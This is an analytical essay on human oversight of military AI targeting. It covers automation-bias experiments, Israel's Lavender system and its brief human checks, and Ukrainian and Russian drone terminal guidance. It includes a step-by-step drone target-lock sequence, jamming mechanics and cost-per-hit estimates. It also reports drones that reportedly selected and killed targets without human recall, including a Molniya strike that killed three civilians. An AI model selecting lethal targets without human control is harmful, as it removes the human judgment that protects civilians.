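Automation bias could make even a longer check less useful than it seems. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested this with a simulated drone mission. In their first experiment, 135 people saw a rapid series of images labelled as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its label, and they had to recall whether it had shown enemies or civilians. After a robot gave its assessment, they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot's assessments were random, but the participants did not know this.

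When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72 per cent to 54, little better than guessing. They were somewhat less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so the prospect of killing made them a little more careful. The task was designed to leave people unsure of their own memory, and they had no intelligence file to consult, so the result applies more to snap judgments than to a proper investigation.

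Military training may make people less likely to accept wrong advice from an AI. Kahn and her co-authors compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases and the public in 9.0 per cent. The figures were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent when only rounds in which the AI was wrong were counted and differences between the groups were adjusted for.

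That is encouraging, but the rates probably understate how often people gave way. The number of rounds analysed is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include many in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. The cadets were also better at the task before they received any advice, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the public's 52. They took the test three years after the public did, in a classroom survey rather than in war. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, although the quality of the advice was random. Telling officers that a program such as Lavender had passed an accuracy test could have a similar effect.

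Giving people more time may not help them catch a machine's mistakes. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) gave 129 people two, five or ten seconds to compare two faces. The researchers then showed participants a recognition system's verdict and truthfully told them that it was right 92.3 per cent of the time. The system improved people's answers at every time limit, but on average they still did worse than the system alone, because they overruled some of its correct answers and accepted some of its errors. Extra time did not significantly reduce how often they accepted its errors.

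In all of these experiments, people formed an opinion before seeing the machine's answer, whereas Lavender's users reportedly started with its answer. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study closer to Lavender's case, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy dropped from 82 to 46 per cent, and inexperienced radiologists' from 80 to 20. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest.

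Deferring to the machine is often sensible, too. Suppose a name on the list has a 90 per cent chance of belonging to a militant, and an officer's quick check gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time. If the check suggests that the person is a civilian, the chance that he is a militant is still

(0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 79 per cent.

If the machine has only a 21 per cent chance of being wrong when an officer doubts a target, he will be right more often if he ignores his doubt. If a fuller check is right 95 per cent of the time, the chance that the machine is right when the check disagrees with it falls to 32 per cent, and he should trust the check. Giving officers better information therefore matters more than urging them to be sceptical. However, Additional Protocol I, which Israel has not joined, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, even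 if he is more likely to be a legitimate target, and a 21 per cent chance of killing the wrong man is substantial doubt.

Better displays can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors in which those who saw a reliability score and a coloured warning beside each AI suggestion reasoned significantly better. Lavender's ratings could have been used in a similar way, to flag borderline names for a longer check, but an army seeking more targets has little reason to do this.

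### Cover or military value

One explanation for the twenty-second check is that the army wanted a human signature for legal and political reasons. B.'s description of himself as a stamp of approval supports this, as does a book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The commander calls people a "bottleneck" in finding and approving targets but leaves the decision to attack with a human. The signature took almost no time, and without it the army would have lost its best answer to journalists, allies and prosecutors.

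The other explanation is that the army used people where they were most useful militarily. Analysts verified senior commanders individually because these targets justified expensive bombs and a mistake might have warned them to hide. For junior suspects, the army used cheap unguided bombs and did hardly any checking. Even the voice check could keep the army from wasting a bomb on a woman whom Lavender had flagged by mistake. People also chose the threshold, the weapon and the moment to strike.

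In the earlier notation, c, the military cost of the human, was close to zero for a twenty-second check. The army would therefore keep the check if it had any military value or reduced criticism, so its survival is poor evidence for either explanation. The army's reported refusal to allow a longer check is more revealing. When the American Patriot missile system misidentified aircraft, it killed allied airmen, which gave their own side strong reason to restore human control. Lavender's misidentifications killed Palestinians, whose deaths added little to v, the military value of the human decision, as officers calculated it. A serious check therefore depended on law, conscience or outside pressure. B. thought the officers' calculation short-sighted, because bereaved families would supply Hamas with recruits for years.

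Some kinds of evidence could separate the explanations.

- Rejection records would show how often analysts refused a name and whether anyone used the refusals to correct the software. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use. An army that kept analysts for their judgment would want to learn from them.
- An inspector could slip the files of known civilians into a training exercise. If analysts approved nearly all of them, the check had no value, however few names they rejected in real operations. A low rejection rate by itself could just mean that the list was good.
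- Time logs from before and after April 2024 would show whether publicity lengthened the checks. If they grew longer while the fighting and the software stayed the same, the army was responding to pressure.
- Secret orders would show whether commanders insisted on human review where they expected nobody to find out.

The reported difference in how senior and junior targets were approved gives some support to the military explanation, because an army concerned only with appearances could have approved every target equally quickly. For junior suspects, though, the officers' accounts fit better with human approval serving as cover than with it having military value.

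### What outside pressure changed

Sources told +972 that by April 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets to bomb in their homes, partly because of American pressure. E. said it stopped mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. By then the army had destroyed or damaged most of Gaza's homes and displaced nearly everyone, so software that linked people to houses was less useful. American pressure may have mattered, but c and v were changing too, and none of the sources said the pressure led to longer checks.

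Limits on civilian deaths had a clearer effect. According to B., the permitted number for a junior target fell from 15 to five after the first week. Officers then struggled to attack because they could not bomb a house when the whole family was home. The army later raised the limit. A low limit can therefore protect people even if officers approve names carelessly. An ally that wants fewer civilian deaths may achieve more by pressing for a low limit than by asking whether a human is in the loop.

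In September 2025 one supplier, Microsoft, cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers. An editor at +972 counts this among the effects of its reporting. The decision concerned mass surveillance, which supplies the kind of data that targeting software needs, but Microsoft did not require anyone to check targets more carefully. Another company could also provide the storage, as other companies took over Maven from Google.

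The same editor says that lawyers have used the magazine's investigations in proceedings at The Hague. In January 2024 the International Court of Justice there ordered Israel to take measures to prevent genocidal acts, in a case brought by South Africa. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court, also in The Hague, issued arrest warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. Israel rejects the accusations. Neither decision depended on targeting software or on how long an officer must examine a name before approving a strike.

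Publicity led the IDF to describe its procedures in unusual detail, and it was still revising that description more than two years later. It now says publicly that an analyst must examine every suggestion and that no tool can be the sole basis for a target. A court or inquiry that obtained the approval records could compare them with that standard. Without those records, outsiders cannot tell whether an officer spent twenty seconds on a target or investigated it carefully, because a human approves the strike in either case.

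## Drones in Ukraine that finish the attack without an operator

Tech.eu's *Make robots fight instead of people* (2026) quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026, as saying that drones carry out more than 95 per cent of battlefield strikes in Ukraine. Most of these drones need a pilot to steer them by radio, and both armies jam the signals. A Ukrainian unit that insists on steering each drone until impact therefore loses most of its drones, whereas the Israeli army could probably have checked its targets for longer without losing many strikes. Russia also has far more soldiers than Ukraine, which is fighting to survive as a state. If military need ever forces people out of lethal decisions, we should expect it to happen in Ukraine.

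### How jamming breaks the link

The most common attack drone is a small quadcopter with a camera and an explosive charge. Its pilot watches the video and steers the drone into the target. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that the drone uses, so that its receiver can no longer pick out the pilot's commands. Radio signals in open air weaken with the square of distance. If the jammer and the pilot's transmitter are equally powerful, the jammer's signal reaches the drone stronger by a factor of

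(D ÷ d)²,

where D is the drone's distance from the pilot and d its distance from the jammer. With the pilot 10 kilometres away and the jammer 300 metres away, the noise is about 1,100 times as strong as the commands. Better antennas and rapid changes of frequency reduce this advantage, but it grows as the drone approaches, so the link tends to fail just before impact.

Kateryna Bondar's CSIS study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones that cover much wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers often disrupt its drones too, and hills and buildings can block the signal between drone and operator. Even when the link holds, the video may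 arrive two or three seconds late, and a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour travels 22 to 33 metres in that time.

### From the lock to the impact

Terminal guidance lets a drone complete its approach without a link to its operator. The rough sequence below is based on CSIS's account of two Ukrainian products and VPK.name's *Украина лидирует в гонке с ИИ*, a Russian summary of a British report.

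1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area and searches the video, part of which the screen enlarges.
2. When a truck comes into view, the pilot marks it and flips a switch. A square appears around the truck.
3. The drone's computer stores the truck's outline, colour and texture. It looks for the same pattern in each new video frame and moves the square to match.
4. A second program steers the drone so that the truck stays in the centre of the picture.
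5. The pilot can still nudge the drone towards a weak point while the link lasts. If the link fails, the drone flies on and hits the truck.

This works only if the pilot can lock on before the jamming becomes too strong. Software used to recognise a target from 300 metres, which is about where the drone enters a portable jammer's zone. Ukrainian developers have extended that distance to an average of one kilometre in combat, so the pilot can lock on about 700 metres before the drone reaches the zone.

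VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack near Borysivka, a village on the Russian border, where a Russian drone team was hiding in warehouses. Jamming had already brought down two ordinary drones. A third pilot used a Bumblebee, a quadcopter with terminal guidance. His navigator compared the picture with a map and confirmed the building, and the pilot switched on the target lock. The drone lost contact near the ground but still hit the wall, and another drone filmed the strike.

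The pilot in that attack chose one building as the target and gave up only the ability to call off the strike during the last few seconds. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses the last 300 metres in 11 seconds, but that is long enough for a soldier to raise his hands or an ambulance to pull up.

An autonomous weapon can use the same camera and computer as a drone with terminal guidance, but the person gives it only an area and a kind of target. Some drones fall between the two. If a truck disappears behind trees and the software locks on to a similar one when it emerges, nobody has chosen the second truck. The software may also mark a target first and leave the pilot to accept it. *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found it, hit it"), a Radio Liberty report by Мартищенко, quotes praise for software that detects a target a kilometre away when "you may not even see" it. A pilot who accepts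 a target he cannot make out has no more basis for his approval than the officers who spent twenty seconds on a name from Lavender.

### A cable in place of the radio

Fibre-optic cable lets a pilot keep control of a drone despite radio jamming. The drone unwinds a spool of very thin glass fibre as it flies. Video and commands travel along the fibre as light, so radio jammers don't affect them. The pilot has a clear picture until impact and can turn the drone away at the last moment. Russia was the first to use these drones in large numbers, notably in its Kursk region in 2024 and 2025, and Ukraine soon built its own.

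The spool of optical fibre takes up weight that could have gone to explosives or batteries, and the fibre can snag or break. The fibre's length limits the drone's range, commonly to between 10 and 20 kilometres, though both armies have used longer spools. Each drone still needs its own pilot, so fibre suits an army that is short of working radio links more than one that is short of people. But because fibre-guided drones work despite jamming, jamming alone does not make it necessary to remove the human, even in the last seconds of an attack.

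### What terminal guidance is worth

According to CSIS, autonomous navigation, including terminal guidance, raises the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but they use or sell the technology, and the figures are their estimates, not results from a controlled trial. A hit means reaching a "reasonable radius", which may disable a tank without destroying it. Highly skilled pilots already hit with 30–50 per cent of their drones, so part of the benefit is that the software makes up for inexperience.

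If a drone hits with probability p, an army needs 1/p drones per hit on average. The table uses the middle of each range. It assumes that a drone costs $500 and that guidance adds $100, the top of the price range CSIS gives for one Ukrainian module.

| Method | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Drones for a 90% chance of at least one hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pilot, no guidance | 15% | 6.7 | 15 | $3,300 |
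| Skilled pilot, no guidance | 40% | 2.5 | 5 | $1,250 |
| Terminal guidance | 75% | 1.3 | 2 | $800 |

CSIS's interviewees similarly reported using one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The fourth column assumes that the drones' chances of success are independent, which makes the unguided ones look more effective than they are, since a jammer that stops the first may stop all fifteen.

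These figures allow a rough comparison of v, the military value of a human decision, with c, the military loss from requiring it, and s, the penalty for removing it. If an army sends out 100 drones a month and requires pilots to steer to the end, it gets 15 hits instead of 75, so c is 60. If those pilots would call off two bad attacks in the last seconds, and each attack would do harm equal to the value of five hits, v is 10. The army would then keep pilots steering only if s were above 50. Hardly anyone outside the army wants to impose such a penalty, because a person has already chosen the target.

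The result is different when software would choose the target. Suppose drones that search by themselves would make 80 good strikes instead of 75 and save pilots' time worth another five units. Then c is only 10. If the software would also make six bad attacks that a pilot would have refused, v is 30, and the army keeps the pilot even without social pressure. Terminal guidance has already recovered most of the strikes lost to jamming, which removes much of the military case for letting drones choose targets.

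That could change if jamming becomes widespread enough to break the link before the pilot can lock on. If terminal guidance then produced only 35 hits, c would rise to 50, and the pilot would keep the choice of target only if s were above 20. A shortage of pilots would also raise c. Terminal guidance currently eases that shortage because a soldier can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS.

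### What Ukraine has automated

Terminal guidance has grown from a small base. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it contracted for nearly two million drones in total. In August 2026 its defence ministry said that units were using more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision and that it wanted to equip every front-line drone with them, according to Фокус's *Тотальная война дронов*. ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* (2026) reports that more than 200 companies were working on such drones and that units could buy 46 products through a state marketplace. These figures include navigation aids and other modest functions, so they are a poor measure of how many drones select targets.

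A June 2025 operation went somewhat beyond an ordinary lock. Ukraine hid drones in trucks, drove them close to Russian air bases and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. УНІАН's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* reports Ukraine's claim that some drones lost their signal, continued along planned routes and armed their warheads automatically when they detected targets. People had chosen the bases and planned the routes, and a parked bomber is easier to identify than a truck on a road, but the software may have determined which aircraft some drones hit.

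The main claim that Ukraine has used fully autonomous drones against people comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the drone maker Aero Center. In June 2026 he told *New Scientist* about a test two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator" mode and attacked whatever their software recognised in a set area. Nobody could see their video or recall them. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Piloted drones later found what he described as a couple of dead soldiers and one truck.

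The evidence for this is thin. OKO.press' *(Mroczna) przyszłość już tu jest* (2026) notes that Kokhanovskyy was not at the test, that no video shows the attacks, and that Ukraine's defence and foreign ministries did not answer questions about the test. Other weapons might have killed the soldiers, since the area was under constant shelling and drone attack. The head of a drone company also has a commercial interest in telling such a story. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the test as unconfirmed.

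An earlier case has the same weakness. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces loyal to Libya's government had used drones, including the Turkish Kargu-2, and other weapons to hunt retreating fighters in 2020. The panel wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". Its report is evidence of what the drone could do, but it did not establish that a Kargu-2 had selected a target by itself or killed anyone. The manufacturer's chief executive said that an operator has to press a button before the drone can attack.

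People with less commercial interest in these drones describe more limited autonomy. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard said that the army had "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance, but not independent killer robots. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose drone regiment did not take part in the 2024 test, said that his unit does not use drones that select and attack targets without an operator.

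### Russia's V2U and Molniya

In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian attack drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. The agency said the drone navigated by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the terrain. Its computer used an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small processor made for robots. Parts from a captured drone can show what its computer can do, but not how often Russian troops let it select a target.

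A strike on 6 July 2026 offers more direct evidence. A Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone, crashed near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* investigation, reports that this drone also carried a Jetson Orin. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this and several other drones. They believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026).

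Russian operators directed the Molniya at the start. It was an autonomous weapon if they chose only a part of the city and the software picked the petrol station. If the operators chose the station themselves, the software only completed their attack. The investigators think the software probably picked it. They work for a country at war with Russia, but their case is stronger than Kokhanovskyy's because they had physical evidence from several attacks.

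Export controls have not kept the Nvidia processor out of Russian drones. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but buyers can find it through resale markets (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*).

### The "Army of Robots"

President Zelensky dismissed Fedorov as defence minister in July 2026. On 26 September, Fedorov launched the "Army of Robots", a private initiative to invest in companies and develop battlefield machines. According to The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative*, its goals include having a humanoid robot kill an enemy soldier within six months, which would be a first, and having robots capture a position without infantry within a year.

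NDTV's *In 'Avengers* (2026) reports that the initiative's website calls for "full autonomy", while the narrator of its promotional video says that people "control the systems from a safe distance". The two statements describe different weapons, and neither specifies who would approve an attack. Both come from publicity aimed at investors and engineers. *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots* (Livingstone, 2026) reports the same deadlines from an interview with Fedorov.

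Ground robots in Ukraine mostly carry supplies and wounded soldiers. NDTV gives the ministry's figure of more than 25,000 such missions in August 2026. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people steered them all remotely. Soldiers still have to occupy captured positions. Fedorov mainly argues that robots should do the most dangerous work so that soldiers can come home, which is no reason to take people out of the decision to fire.

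### Why a person still picks the target

CSIS attributed the lack of full autonomy at the end of 2024 mainly to the limits of the technology, which worked poorly in bad weather and against camouflaged or fast-moving targets. One Ukrainian product could recognise infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks, but recognising the type of target does not establish which side it belongs to. Both armies drive similar vehicles and wear similar equipment, often covered by mud or netting.

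Suppose a Ukrainian drone attacks the first truck it recognises in an area near the front that contains nine Russian trucks and three Ukrainian ones. It has a one in four chance of hitting its own side. Deeper in Russian-held territory, where there might be twenty military trucks and five civilian ones, the drone would not endanger Ukrainian troops but would still have a one in five chance of hitting a civilian truck. Hitting its own trucks directly weakens Ukraine's army, while hitting civilian ones matters to Ukraine partly because the people in occupied towns are its own citizens. A Russian commander attacking Zaporizhzhia, far from any Russian troops, may give very little weight to either kind of mistake.

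An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to remain for similar reasons. He warns that a system error during a 200-kilometre flight could make a drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians. But he would let the operator guide the drone to the right area and leave it to search from there, which would keep a person involved but not have them choose the target.

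Price is a weaker reason. A simple guidance module is cheap. A processor that can search for targets may cost a few hundred dollars, which is a lot for a drone that explodes on its first flight but far less than a tank is worth. Enemies can also make mistakes more expensive by building decoys. CSIS describes software that detects some decoys better than people do, but developers have to keep retraining it as the decoys change.

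### Whether pressure slowed anything

One Ukrainian rule may have kept people in control despite military demand. Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* reports Kokhanovskyy's claim that the defence ministry bars full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and that this is why nobody expanded his company's experiment. Other speakers at the same event said that a person must identify and confirm the target. If they are right, the rule has held back a weapon that its maker says works, even though Ukraine badly needs one.

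The ministry has not published its reasons, so we cannot tell whether the rule comes from outside pressure or from doubts about the software. Kokhanovskyy now works on drones that intercept Shaheds, the uncrewed aircraft Russia uses to bomb Ukrainian cities, and 24 Канал's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* reports that a person must confirm even these attacks. Public revulsion at machines killing people can hardly explain that, since nobody is aboard a Shahed. The ministry may be concerned about Ukrainian aircraft in the same sky, or officials may have written one rule for every kind of drone.

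Law probably has some influence. Polozhukhno cited international humanitarian law and the need to avoid civilian deaths when he explained his unit's practice. OKO.press points out that keeping an operator also protects those higher up, because the operator can take the blame for an unlawful attack. But Ukrainian law does not define an autonomous weapon, and a ministry can relax its own rule without asking parliament. Kokhanovskyy said officials were already discussing this with companies. Ukraine has also suspended its landmine treaty obligations for the duration of the war, so it would probably drop a rule about drones if officials thought the rule was losing them the war.

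Ukraine depends on foreign weapons, money and intelligence, so its allies could penalise it heavily over autonomy, but there is no public sign that any of them has threatened to. Britain announced £500,000 in March 2026 to help establish an AI centre in Ukraine's defence ministry, and Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, is the first lead investor in Fedorov's fund. Ukrainian officials may still worry about opinion abroad. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the government-backed English-language outlet UNITED24 Media, at least treats the question as one that foreigners are asking.

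Public pressure in Ukraine seems to favour more technology. Thousands of Ukrainians protested for weeks after Fedorov's dismissal to demand his return. Their reasons went beyond drones, but they were supporting a minister who had predicted that autonomous drones would fight each other. As the surveys suggested, a war for survival has raised c and apparently lowered s.

A comparison of the Ukrainian and Russian armies gives the pressure explanation some support. Both face heavy jamming, but Ukraine answers to allies and has a relatively free press, while Russia does not allow open opposition to the war. Ukraine reportedly forbids software to select the final target, and Russia is reportedly testing software that does. But Ukraine also has more to lose from mistakes near its own people, so the two countries differ in v as well as s. Terminal guidance is a clearer case because it spread on both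 sides without visible resistance. Pressure may have delayed target selection by software in Ukraine, but the software's poor quality explains the delay at least as well.

### The spread to other armies

Terminal guidance is already an international business. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* describes the Hornet, a Perennial Autonomy attack drone that uses it, and a module that The Fourth Law sells for several drone models. Each side also studies the other's weapons. Russian analysts wrote two technical reports on a captured Bumblebee, and in June 2026 Ukraine opened a platform that gives approved companies and foreign partners access to its studies of captured Russian weapons. CSIS reports that each side can copy the other's hardware within weeks, though encryption slows the copying of software.

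Other armies have little political reason to hesitate over terminal guidance, which even the American directive exempts from senior review. There is far less evidence that armies outside this war are copying drones that search for their own targets. But the technical gap between the two is shrinking. The Fourth Law told CSIS that it planned to combine terminal guidance, automatic bomb release and target recognition, so that a pilot would only launch the drone and give it a point on the map. An army that buys terminal guidance today may need little more than a software update to do the same.
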